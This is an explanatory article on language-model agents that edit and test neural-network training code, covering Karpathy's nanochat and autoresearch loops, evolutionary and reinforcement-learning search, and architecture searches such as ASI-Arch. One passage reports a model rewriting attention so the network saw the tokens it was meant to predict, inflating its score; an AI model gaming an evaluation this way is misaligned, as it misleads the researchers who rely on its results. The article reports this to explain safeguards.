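# Language models as designers of neural networks and training code, and what their results say about automated AI research

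## What can be changed in the way a model is trained

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make one, engineers write a training program that feeds the network a large amount of text in batches. After each batch, the program slightly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. The training recipe is everything that determines how training runs: the network's architecture, the data, the loss function, the optimizer, the schedules and many numerical settings. Until recently, people worked out recipes mostly by hand. Language models now do part of that work by proposing changes and writing the code. When they run as agents, in a loop with tools for editing files, running programs and reading the results, they also test what they have written. Because these recipes produce AI systems, this work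 bears on whether AI could speed up its own development, and by how much, which people were asking long before language models existed.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a public code base small enough to show all the parts of training. It takes a GPT-style model from raw text to a working chat window. A public leaderboard tracks the hours of training needed to beat GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score over 22 standard tests. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. In early March 2026, nanochat reached the same level in about two hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, for about $48.

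### Validation loss and bits per byte

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 when p is 0.25 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training lowers the average loss on the training text. Validation loss is the same average on text held out from training, where memorising the training text doesn't help. A lower validation loss is better.

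The average has one awkward property: it depends on how the text is cut up. A larger vocabulary means fewer, longer tokens, and each of them is harder to guess. nanochat's *Loss evaluation*, a documentation page, gives the usual remedy, which is to divide by the bytes of text instead of by the tokens:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × total bytes)

The ln 2 converts natural-log units into bits. Suppose a passage of 4,500 bytes makes 1,000 tokens and the average loss per token is 2.34. The total loss is 2,340, or 0.75 bits per byte. If a second tokenizer splits the same passage into 900 tokens and the average loss rises to 2.60, the total is still 2,340, or 0.75 bits per byte. The model is exactly as good as before, although its loss per token is higher.

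Bits per byte still depends on which text the model predicts. When nanochat's dataset changed in March 2026, the figure dropped from about 0.746 to 0.719, but Karpathy warned that the two numbers were not comparable because the validation text had changed along with the training text.

### The parts of a recipe

The architecture is the calculation that the network performs. Changing it can produce a better model with the same computing, or an equally good one with less. nanochat uses a Transformer, a stack of layers that alternately mix information between positions in the text (attention) and process each position by itself. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) lists its departures from the textbook version, most of which take a line or two of code. One replaces the standard activation function with `F.relu(x).square()`, which takes less computing. Another limits three of every four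 layers to looking back 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048, which saves computing without reducing quality. A third adds two learnable numbers per layer that blend the network's original input back in, and it lowered the loss by 0.003 to 0.01 bits per byte at every model size.

In pretraining, the long first stage on raw text, the loss function is nearly always the one described above, a single call in the code. Researchers can change it by adding a term, such as a penalty on extreme outputs, or by weighting some tokens more than others. nanochat does something close to this by squeezing the network's raw scores with `15 * tanh(logits / 15)` before it computes the loss. Such changes are usually meant to make training steadier or the final model better. Researchers who change the training loss still need the original for evaluation, because a redefined loss can fall without the model's predictions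 improving.

The optimizer turns each batch's gradient (how every parameter would have to move to lower the loss) into an update. A better optimizer reaches the same loss in fewer steps. nanochat uses AdamW, long the standard choice, for the embeddings and scalar parameters, and a newer method called Muon for the large weight matrices. A change to the optimizer may be a new fifty-line update rule or one edited constant.

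Schedules control how settings change over a training run. This category also includes the batch size and the length of the run. Changes of this kind often involve only a single number. nanochat's batch of half a million tokens suited a 12-layer model, but Karpathy found that a batch of a million worked better for a 26-layer model. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes, doubling the batch size cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.91 to 2.76 hours.

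Changing the training data gave the largest single improvement on that leaderboard. Switching from FineWeb-Edu to NVIDIA's ClimbMix, both filtered web corpora, cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The code change was little more than downloading a different dataset, but finding one that helped was harder. Karpathy had tried several others, and all of them had made results worse.

Kernels are the small programs that carry out single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, on the GPU. A better kernel shortens the wall-clock time without changing the loss after a given number of steps, apart from rounding. Changing the numerical precision can affect both. Moving most of nanochat's matrix multiplications to 8-bit numbers made each step slightly worse but much faster. The run that introduced this change, which also trained a somewhat larger model for less time, took 2.91 hours compared with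 3.04.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The first version of nanochat, as the programmer Simon Willison described it in October 2025, trained on 568,000 further examples, mostly conversations and multiple-choice questions, and then on another 21,400 for fine-tuning proper. Wang (2026), who went through the code in a machine learning blog, describes a very simple reinforcement learning stage in which the model attempts grade-school mathematics problems and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. Possible changes to post-training include a new reward or a new rule for weighting the attempts. Such changes can improve how the model responds to requests for help, which validation loss on web text measures poorly.

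### Compute multipliers

Researchers compare such different changes by how much compute each one saves. For a Transformer, a common estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (excluding embeddings) and D is the number of training tokens. If a model with 100 million parameters reaches some validation loss after 2 billion tokens, its training takes 6 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. If a new recipe brings the same model to the same loss after 1 billion tokens, training takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, half as many, so the recipe has a compute multiplier of 2. A recipe with greater algorithmic efficiency gets the same result from less compute, or a better result from the same amount. Small multipliers can be multiplied together if they are independent, but that is a big assumption. Ten independent gains of 5% would give a multiplier of 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6.

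Two recipes seldom reach exactly the same loss, so researchers estimate the multiplier from a curve. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how Transformers encode word order, trains the baseline at several sizes, connects the points of loss against the logarithm of compute, and reads off how much compute the baseline would have needed to match the new variant. The paper notes that straight lines between widely spaced points overstate the multiplier. The true curve lies below those lines, so they make the baseline look worse between the points than it is.

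A multiplier can also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines it as a function f(C) of compute, where training the new way with C/f(C) matches training the old way with C. A change with a multiplier of 1.1 on a small model could have a multiplier of 2 on a large one, or give no benefit there.

Counting operations also leaves out speed. A kernel that halves the training time without removing any arithmetic has a compute multiplier of 1. Contests and agent experiments often fix the time instead, in which case a gain has to come from processing more tokens or learning more from each one, according to *Large Discovery Models* (2026). Between late January and early March 2026, nanochat's training time fell from 3.04 to 1.80 hours, a speed-up of 1.7, partly from doing the arithmetic faster rather than doing less of it.

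### Automated search before language models

Researchers tried to automate this work before language models could do it. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller wrote a description of an architecture piece by piece. The program then built that network, trained it, measured its accuracy on a validation set, and used the accuracy as the reward for training the controller. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best design had an error rate of 3.65%, which was 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best of a similar type, and it ran 1.05 times as fast. On a language benchmark, the method produced a new recurrent cell that outperformed the widely used LSTM.

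The image result was a narrow win, and it took 800 GPUs three to four weeks, or roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). Methods that needed less computing quickly followed. Many were evolutionary. They kept a population of architectures, altered some at random, trained them, and replaced the worse ones with the better ones. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) notes that evolution is also easier to spread over many machines.

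Whatever the search method, people decided in advance which types of layer were available, which settings each layer had and how layers could connect, and the search could only recombine those options. It could pick a filter size, for example, but couldn't create a new kind of layer or detect that the learning rate was wrong. Well-chosen options already reflected much of what people knew about good networks, so it was never quite clear how much of a result was due to the search.

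*AutoML-Zero* (2020) did away with the menu entirely. Its programs started out empty, and evolution filled them by random edits with basic mathematical operations. On simple tasks it arrived at neural networks trained by gradient descent, although no one had built these in. When it started from an existing algorithm, it added something like dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network to reduce memorising) where the task called for it, and a falling learning rate where training had to be fast. But the programs were tiny, and working algorithms are so sparse in a space like this that random edits nearly always miss them.

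So a program could search a narrow space well or a wide one almost blindly. Language models ease this trade-off. They write ordinary code, so the search can include any program that runs, and they have been trained on a great deal of machine learning research, so their edits are far from random. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) describes a system that writes complete trainable networks without a seed architecture or a hand-specified search space. In *Large Discovery Models*, the language model chooses which numbers in a training script to tune and adds new ones when progress stalls.

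A language model can also set the rest of the training recipe. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compares its setup with an earlier system, einspace, which trained every candidate on six of the datasets for 64 epochs at a learning rate of 0.04. The language model instead set a recipe for each dataset, with initial learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.2. This flexibility can help because a good architecture can score badly under a fixed recipe if it needs a lower learning rate. But if the architecture and the recipe both change, a better score alone doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

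### Three claims about AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve the next AI systems, which then improve their own successors, with less and less human work. The article *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet". Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims that need quite different evidence.

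The most modest claim about automated AI research, that AI can find an improvement, is true. In March 2026, Karpathy let an agent experiment by itself on a 12-layer version of his nanochat model. The changes it found also worked on the 24-layer version, where they cut the training time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

The claim that AI does research unaided goes much further. In that experiment, Karpathy chose the problem and the measure of success, and decided afterwards what went into the code base. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a public version of the setup released the same month, lets the agent rewrite the model, the optimizer and the training loop but not the evaluation. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call this bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external test. They contrast it with open-ended self-improvement,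 where the system also revises the test, and find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed are about the bounded kind. Research also includes much more than experiments. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, including keeping large clusters healthy and catching problems in live training runs. Speeding up a small training script involves only a few of them. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

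Even if agents did excellent research, AI research would not accelerate itself unless their improvements reached the agents themselves. The improvements to nanochat don't reach the agent, at least not directly, because the agent is a frontier model and it speeds up the training of a model that Karpathy likens to a kindergartener. The parts of the work that have not sped up also limit the overall gain. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes half of the work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole goes only 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Once Claude was writing most of the company's code, human review of that code became a bottleneck.

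## Setting up a loop in which a language model edits and tests training code

The agent that sped up nanochat worked in a search loop. It changed the training code, ran it, compared the score with the best so far, and kept or discarded the change. Whoever sets up such a loop has to decide what the agent may edit, how long each trial runs, what counts as a better score, when to keep a change, and what the agent can look up about earlier trials.

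### The parts of the loop

In autoresearch, Karpathy's public version of the loop, the agent may edit only one file, `train.py`. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) puts the code at 630 lines of Python, orders of magnitude less than a frontier model's training code. A second file, `prepare.py`, loads the data and computes the score, and the agent may not edit it. The person writes `program.md`, a page of instructions in plain English. Karpathy thinks of this as programming the research organisation instead of the Python.

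The agent must not be able to edit the scoring code, because it could then lower the loss without improving the model. Locking the file isn't always enough. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a larger loop, built at Stanford, in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Several times during development, a language model rewrote the attention mechanism in a way that let the network see tokens it was supposed to predict. The group then scored every trained network with a function that predicts one token at a time, which prevents this leak.

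Each trial in autoresearch trains for exactly five minutes of wall-clock time, not counting start-up and compilation, which allows about twelve trials an hour, or a hundred in a night. Because every trial gets the same time, the version with the lower loss at the end is the better one, even if the agent has doubled the model's size or halved the batch. However, scores depend on the hardware. In a 16-GPU version that users discussed on Hacker News, the agent had both H100 and H200 GPUs and found that trials on the H200s scored better. It began to screen ideas on the H100s and rerun the promising ones on the H200s. If it had missed the difference, it could have attributed a gain from the hardware to an edit.

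The score is validation loss in bits per byte. According to the tutorial *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, the evaluation covers 40 × 524,288 tokens, or about 21 million, and the context length stays at 2,048 tokens.

The agent first runs the unmodified code to get a baseline. It then edits the code, commits the change in git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, and runs the new version. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the commit and builds the next edit on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version. According to a guide by the software company Verdent, Karpathy's instructions also tell the agent to reject a tiny improvement that makes the code ugly and to always welcome a deletion that doesn't hurt performance, though no program checks this. The instructions also forbid the agent to stop and ask whether to continue, since "the human might be asleep".

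The agent records each trial as a line in a table, `results.tsv`, with the commit, the loss, the memory used, the outcome and a short description.

### What autoresearch found

VentureBeat reported that in one overnight run, the agent made 126 trials and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. According to the agent's session report on GitHub, it began by applying changes found in an earlier run: a halved batch, a nine-layer network, more layers with a short attention window, and a different constant in the encoding of word order. It spent most of the night on other changes, and the most interesting discoveries concerned initialization (the random values that the parameters have before training) and weight decay (a steady pull on the parameters towards zero).

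The better-known run used a private version of autoresearch on a 12-layer model. Over about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Those 20 or so changes cut the 24-layer model's training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Only 576 consecutive five-minute trials fit into 48 hours, so this version probably ran shorter trials or several at once.

Most of the changes Karpathy singled out fixed things he had left untuned or got wrong. The agent corrected the AdamW optimizer's beta constants, which control how quickly the influence of past gradients fades, and tuned the weight decay schedule. It added regularization to the value embeddings, extra tables of learned numbers that feed into attention, where Karpathy had used none. It also found an oversight in how the code scaled attention, which affects how sharply the network concentrates on a few positions in the text. The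 individual gains could be small, since twenty equal and independent gains that together save 11% of the time are worth about 0.6% each.

Karpathy trained the new version five times, and its average CORE score was 0.2690, well above the 0.2565 needed, so the gain on the larger model was not the result of one lucky run. According to the nanochat leaderboard notes, the launch command differed from the previous record's only in using 8.7 training tokens per parameter instead of 9.5. Most of the saving therefore came from stopping about 8% earlier. Karpathy could probably have stopped a little earlier still, but the validation loss of 0.71808 was only just below the previous record's 0.71854.

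Kahn reports that some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the older automated search over architectures and settings. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search had been useless by comparison, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and has access to the internet. One Hacker News user agreed in theory but argued that Bayesian optimization would have found most of the agent's actual changes much faster. That method fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next settings.

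The critics have a fair point about the list of kept changes. Beta constants and decay schedules are numbers, and an ordinary tuner could have searched them if someone had listed them beforehand. But it could not have searched for a regularizer missing from the code, because nobody would have listed it. Karpathy accepted that the agent falls back on something like tuning unless it gets more specific instructions. For a second round, he added a line to `program.md` telling it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code base of a public speedrun. The agent did more tuning but also wrote new architecture code, including two components called the smear gate and the backout skip connection. The time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The added line had changed the kind of improvement the loop found, although the inspiration came from work that people had already done.

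### Choosing the next trial

Autoresearch always builds on the best version so far. This is greedy search, or hill climbing:

```
best = baseline
best_loss = run(baseline)
repeat:
    candidate = model.edit(best, record)
    loss = run(candidate)
    record.add(candidate, loss)
    if loss < best_loss:
        best, best_loss = candidate, loss
```

Greedy search is simple, but it can get stuck. Suppose a larger network would improve the score, but only with a lower learning rate. The agent tries the larger network, gets a worse score and discards the change. It then tries the lower rate on the old network, gets a worse score again and discards that change too. A language model may avoid this by predicting that the two changes work together and making both in one edit.

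More GPUs make such combinations easier to find. In the 16-GPU version, the agent could test a dozen variants at once in five minutes. It reached the single-GPU result in an eighth of the time but used twice as much GPU time. In principle, an agent with one GPU should never need more trials than an agent with sixteen, because it can use each result to choose the next trial. One commenter concluded that the agent reasons poorly from one result to the next, since otherwise working in sequence should have had the advantage.

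An evolutionary search keeps weaker versions alive too, and here the language model makes the changes that older methods made at random:

```
population = several programs, each with its score
repeat:
    parents = sample(population, favouring good scores)
    child = model.combine_or_modify(parents)
    population.add(child, run(child))
    population.remove(some weak programs)
```

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was an early evolutionary search that used a language model to write new programs. It looked for programs that solve mathematical problems and divided its population into islands, groups that evolve separately, so that one early success could not take over the whole search. Later systems such as AlphaEvolve, whose GPU code is discussed below, also used an evolutionary approach.

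Tree search records which version each program came from. The model writes several independent drafts, and every later version hangs beneath the one it modifies:

```
tree = several independent drafts, each run once
repeat:
    node = choose(tree)
    if node crashed:
        child = model.repair(node)
    else:
        child = model.improve(node)
    run(child)
    attach child beneath node
```

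AIDE, a 2025 agent for machine learning engineering, works this way. When one branch stops improving, the search can return to an older one, and it can keep working on a promising draft that has a bug. The search depends heavily on the `choose` step. If that step always picks the draft with the best score, then after the first drafts the search is almost the same as hill climbing. Spreading trials evenly wastes most of them on weak drafts.

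In all of these methods, the language model itself stays the same, and earlier results can help it only by appearing in its prompt. Reinforcement learning uses the results to change the model's parameters:

```
repeat:
    ideas = model.propose(many ideas)
    rewards = run(each idea), with 0 for a failure
    update model so that ideas with
        above-average rewards become more likely
```

After enough rounds, the model should propose better ideas without seeing any history. But each update needs a large batch of finished experiments, so trying the method on training code takes a lot of compute.

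### Evolution and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

To try both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, Si and colleagues built an automated executor, which takes a batch of ideas in ordinary English and returns a score for each. A language model turns each idea into code by writing ten candidate patches in parallel. If a patch doesn't fit the baseline code, the model gets up to two chances to revise it. The executor uses the first patch that fits. A scheduler then finds free GPUs, and a worker runs the experiment and uploads the logs.

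The pretraining task came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a validation loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. Runs of very different lengths would have been awkward to schedule, so Si and colleagues fixed the training time at 25 minutes during the search and used 1/loss as the reward. They measured the time to reach 3.28 only for the best solution.

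The post-training task was to improve on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. In this task, GRPO trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. The task's score was the highest validation accuracy the model reached within a fixed training time.

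The first difficulty was writing code that ran. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, implemented 50 of its own ideas, the code ran for 90% of them on the pretraining task and 84% on the post-training task. When GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas instead, the rates were 78% and 42%. A failed run is therefore weak evidence against an idea, because another model might have written code that worked.

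The evolutionary search ran for ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round for pretraining and 50 for post-training. After the first round, the model generated half of the new ideas from prompts that contained earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, with instructions to combine their strengths. For the other half, the model received a random sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something different. The share of combinations grew in later rounds.

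| Result in Si and colleagues | Post-training: accuracy | Pretraining: time to loss 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training is the best student solution from a Stanford graduate course on language models, where students had the same training time as the search. The search beat it by 0.6 percentage points after generating hundreds of ideas, so the comparison is better described as a draw. On pretraining, the search nearly halved the baseline's time, but the best entry in the public contest was more than nine times faster than the search's result. That entry drew on a long series of records by people who built on one another's work.

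Sonnet found the winning post-training recipe mainly by removing importance reweighting and clipping, which GRPO uses to correct for outdated samples and to limit the size of updates. It then tuned the settings precisely, and reached its best score in the second round. Claude 4.5 Opus won on pretraining by combining architecture changes, new settings and a moving average of the network's parameters. It reached a loss of 3.141 in the ninth round, compared with 3.255 for the baseline. Of the three models, only Opus kept improving with more rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

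The models learned from the results in their prompts. Si and colleagues compared three rounds of the search using GPT-5 with the same number of ideas sampled independently, and the search did clearly better from the first round after the initial batch. On pretraining, 85% of GPT-5's ideas went beyond tuning and needed code that the baseline did not support. These ideas were riskier, with an average loss of 3.894 against 3.254 for changes of settings, but the best of them reached 3.170, compared with 3.195 for the best change of settings.

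A sensible-sounding idea could greatly reduce accuracy. Sonnet suggested rewarding answers that differ from the others in their group, much as a research paper had proposed a few months earlier. Accuracy in this setup was 19.2%, compared with 48% for the baseline, a drop that would have been hard to predict from the idea's description.

Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to propose ideas. Each update on the pretraining task used a batch of 128 ideas, each run on eight GPUs, for a total of 1,024 GPUs. The average reward rose on both tasks. On post-training, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 updates, still below the unmodified baseline's 48%. Failed runs counted as zero, so the average could rise simply because more ideas ran successfully. The best idea in each batch showed no clear improvement.

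Meanwhile, the ideas became more alike. At the start of pretraining, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of either replacing one standard normalization layer (RMSNorm) with another (LayerNorm) or averaging the network's parameters over several checkpoints. That number had risen to 119 of 128 by update 68. The model's reasoning before each proposal also became much shorter. Training discouraged proposals that followed long reasoning, since these failed to run more often, probably because they were more complicated.

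This outcome is unsurprising given how the reward was calculated. An idea that ran but left the loss at 3.255 received a reward of 1/3.255, or 0.307. An idea that matched the record of 3.141 would have received 0.318, and a crash received zero. An idea that could match the record would therefore have had to run more than 96% of the time to get the same average reward as a harmless change that always ran. In research, finding an excellent idea usually matters more than avoiding failures, because one such idea can make up for a hundred failed ones.

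Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task: showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer output, and penalising ideas similar to those from the previous round. The length reward kept the reasoning from getting shorter and the similarity penalty kept the ideas varied, but neither produced clearly better ideas. They ended these runs early, so a longer run or a different reward might still work. So far, the evolutionary search has produced better results on these tasks. Its best recipes come from small models, and Si and colleagues did not test whether they work at larger scale.

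### What a long run has to remember

An agent whose parameters don't change relies on records of earlier trials to learn from them. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. If each of 700 trials left 3,000 tokens of code changes and training output, the full record would be 2.1 million tokens long. Even if that fits in the context, the few useful results are hard to find.

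Autoresearch therefore keeps its memory in files. The best code is always in `train.py`, and the results table has one line for each discarded edit. The agent can consult this table without keeping every training log in its context. The session reports on GitHub condense each session further, to a list of the main gains, the dead ends and the earlier findings that held up. A new agent can begin where the last one stopped, as the agent in the overnight run did.

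Summaries also pass on mistakes. Karpathy found that one gain from an earlier run, a warmup over the first 5% of training, did not reproduce, and commented that "these things are fragile." If a summary lists such a gain as established, later agents will build on it unless they test it again. When agents share results, a mistake can spread to more of them. On the night of March 8, 2026, 35 agents on a network run by the company Hyperspace AI ran 333 experiments and shared their successes as they went. VentureBeat reports that when one agent found a better initialization, 23 others adopted it within hours. That saved a lot of duplicate work, but it also meant that about two thirds of the agents were relying on the same result.

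Si and colleagues handled the limit by sampling. When the model had to invent something new, they filled its context with randomly selected past ideas, good and bad. Gu, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory*, used a much smaller memory. Their loop designs image classifiers, trains each for a single pass through the data, and keeps a record of only the last five attempts. Each entry contains the problem that the language model identified in the previous design, the change it suggested, and the result, either an accuracy or an error message. In one call, the language model reads this record and suggests an improvement, and in another it writes the code. The prompt also includes the best design so far, so that design remains available after its entry has been dropped from the record.

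With this setup, DeepSeek-Coder, a small model with 6.7 billion parameters, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 28.2% for its first working design to 69.2% after 2,000 attempts. A search of this length took about 18 hours on one consumer GPU. When Gu and colleagues removed the record of past attempts, the search stagnated or got worse on all three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it found a design with an accuracy of about 66% but then lost it.

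Gu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to remembering failures. FunSearch and similar methods show the language model mainly programs that scored well, so the model can't distinguish an untried idea from one that has already failed many times. It also can't see why a design failed. A design that crashed over mismatched dimensions may need only a one-line repair, while one that trained properly and scored badly is probably a poor design. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of remembering failures, because it compared a record of successes and failures with no record at all, and not with a record of successes alone. It also didn't test windows longer than five.

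A window of five attempts can be too short. On ImageNette, a dataset with larger images, only 13 of DeepSeek-Coder's 2,000 designs ran, all within the first 30 attempts. After that, the window held only errors. The prompt still included the best working design, but no longer showed which changes had led to it. A complete log outside the context is easy to keep, and an agent that keeps failing could search it for the last change that worked. People also need the log to check how many trials were run, because a small gain is weaker evidence when it is the best of 700 trials than when it is the best of five.

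## Searching for new network architectures

Karpathy's agent could change almost anything in a training recipe. Other loops search only for an architecture, as automated search did before language models. Whoever sets one up has to decide whether the language model chooses from a fixed set of components or writes its own code, whether it starts from a known design or from scratch, and how much to train each candidate.

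### A menu or free code

A language model choosing from a menu can only combine parts that people have listed, but nearly every network it proposes runs. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?* with a method called GENIUS. In one test, GPT-4 chose one of three blocks for each of an image classifier's eight layers, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 networks. Some of the same researchers had already trained all of them for an earlier benchmark, so the accuracy of any network could be looked up in a table. GPT-4 proposed ten networks per run and received the accuracy of each before proposing the next. Its result ranked 8th of 6,561 in the best run and 61st in the worst.

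Random search would have done much worse. The best of n random picks from N networks has an expected rank of (N + 1)/(n + 1), or about 597th for ten picks. Matching GPT-4's worst run would take about 107 random picks. However, GPT-4 may have memorized these networks, since the benchmark was public and Zheng and colleagues could not rule out that its training data included the answers. The best conventional methods also did better than GPT-4 on another table of this kind, reaching 73.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, while GPT-4's networks averaged 70.9%.

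A language model that writes free-form code can use network components that nobody listed in advance. Chen, Dohan and So (2023), in *EvoPrompting*, built an evolutionary search around PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the code of two earlier networks, each under a heading that gave its size and accuracy. The prompt ended with a heading for a third network, with a target size 10% below the smaller of the two and a target accuracy 2% above the better one, and PaLM wrote the code to go under it. The search depended on choosing the example networks by score. When the researchers picked them at random, the search stopped improving after about 200 programs and did no better than prompting PaLM with only the human-written starting designs.

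The harder test was to design networks that learn classical algorithms such as sorting. The new designs beat the best human one on 21 of 30 algorithms. One design halved some of the inputs to a step and replaced a maximum with an average, and accuracy on quicksort rose from 64.6% to 85.2% with slightly fewer parameters. But the search started from nine variants of the human design and could rewrite only one component, so people had still designed most of the network.

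Most searches would require too much computation if they fully trained every candidate. A GENIUS search on ImageNet, a large image collection, trained candidates for 20 passes through the data and the final network for 500. In a separate comparison of trial lengths, trials of 10 passes led to a final accuracy of 76.4% and trials of 20 passes led to 76.7%. Trials of 30 or 40 passes took more computation without improving accuracy further.

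### ASI-Arch and linear attention

Several larger searches have since looked for alternatives to standard attention. In a Transformer, attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that work. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each token, so the work only doubles. In DeltaNet, a human design, the memory is a matrix S. Each token produces a key k and a value v, and S k is the value that the memory currently returns for that key. The update moves it towards v:

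S ← S + β(v − S k)kᵀ

If k has length 1 and β is 1, the memory returns exactly v for k afterwards. A smaller β corrects only part of the error.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 to improve on DeltaNet. One agent proposes a design and writes the code, a second trains the network and has the code fixed if it crashes, and a third analyses the result. The first agent also receives notes from about 100 research papers.

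The search ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained the top five at 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

| Average accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters (%) | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
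|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five ASI-Arch designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

The best design gained 0.97 percentage points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34, but the difference between them is only 0.63 points. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, mostly because it did 6.6 points worse on a single test of yes-or-no questions. Since one test can move the average by half a point, a lead of one point isn't very secure. The average gain of the five designs was also smaller on the new tests (0.29 points) than on those that had guided the search (0.77). The text predictions are better evidence. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 17.00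 to 15.77 on Wikipedia text.

But the five designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. All the models trained on the same 15 billion tokens, so in the time each of the five took, DeltaNet could have trained on at least a fifth more text.

The first version of the paper drew much ridicule. It called the system superintelligence for AI research, compared the designs to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, and announced a scaling law for scientific discovery because the number of record designs rose in a nearly straight line with the amount of computing used. Online critics suspected that the winners were many similar designs with lucky scores. They also objected that a third of each design's score came from another language model's opinion, which a persuasive description might raise. The evidence for the scaling law is also weak, because any search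 with a constant success rate produces a straight line. Still, the engineering worked, and in a later comparison 37% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid design, against 8% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system, with the same language model.

Most of the ideas were not new. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each component, and it classed 10% of components as original across all designs and under 7% in the best 105. The best designs mostly added gates and extra paths, both well tested. *ASI-Evolve (2026)*, a follow-up that also covers training data and algorithms, reports a similar advantage over Mamba2.

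### A search with equal computing

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. It gave every architecture the same amount of computing, so a design that needed more computing per token trained on less text. It also started from a stronger human design, Gated DeltaNet-2. Sixteen agents proposed changes one at a time. They all ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but each had notes on a different field. In 80 rounds they tested 63 designs at 150 million parameters.

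The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector `c` to the matrix `S`. The vector contributes the same information whatever the network looks up, and the matrix contributes the part that depends on the key. One agent had corrected the matrix first. Another then proposed the opposite order. Without the gates and normalization, the change looks like this:

```
# before: correct the matrix first
error = v - (c + S @ k)
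S = S + b * outer(error, k)
error = v - (c + S @ k)
c = c + a * error

# after: correct the shared vector first
error = v - (c + S @ k)
c = c + a * error
error = v - (c + S @ k)
S = S + b * outer(error, k)
```

The first order had improved text prediction but weakened common-sense reasoning and retrieval from the context. In the new order, the matrix only has to store what the vector can't. An ordinary tuner would not have found this change, just as it would not have found the regularizer missing from nanochat.

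At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.05 to 15.74 and raised average accuracy on eight common-sense tests from 52.7% to 54.5%. Its advantage in finding a fact planted in a long text shrank from 4.0 percentage points at the small size to 0.4.

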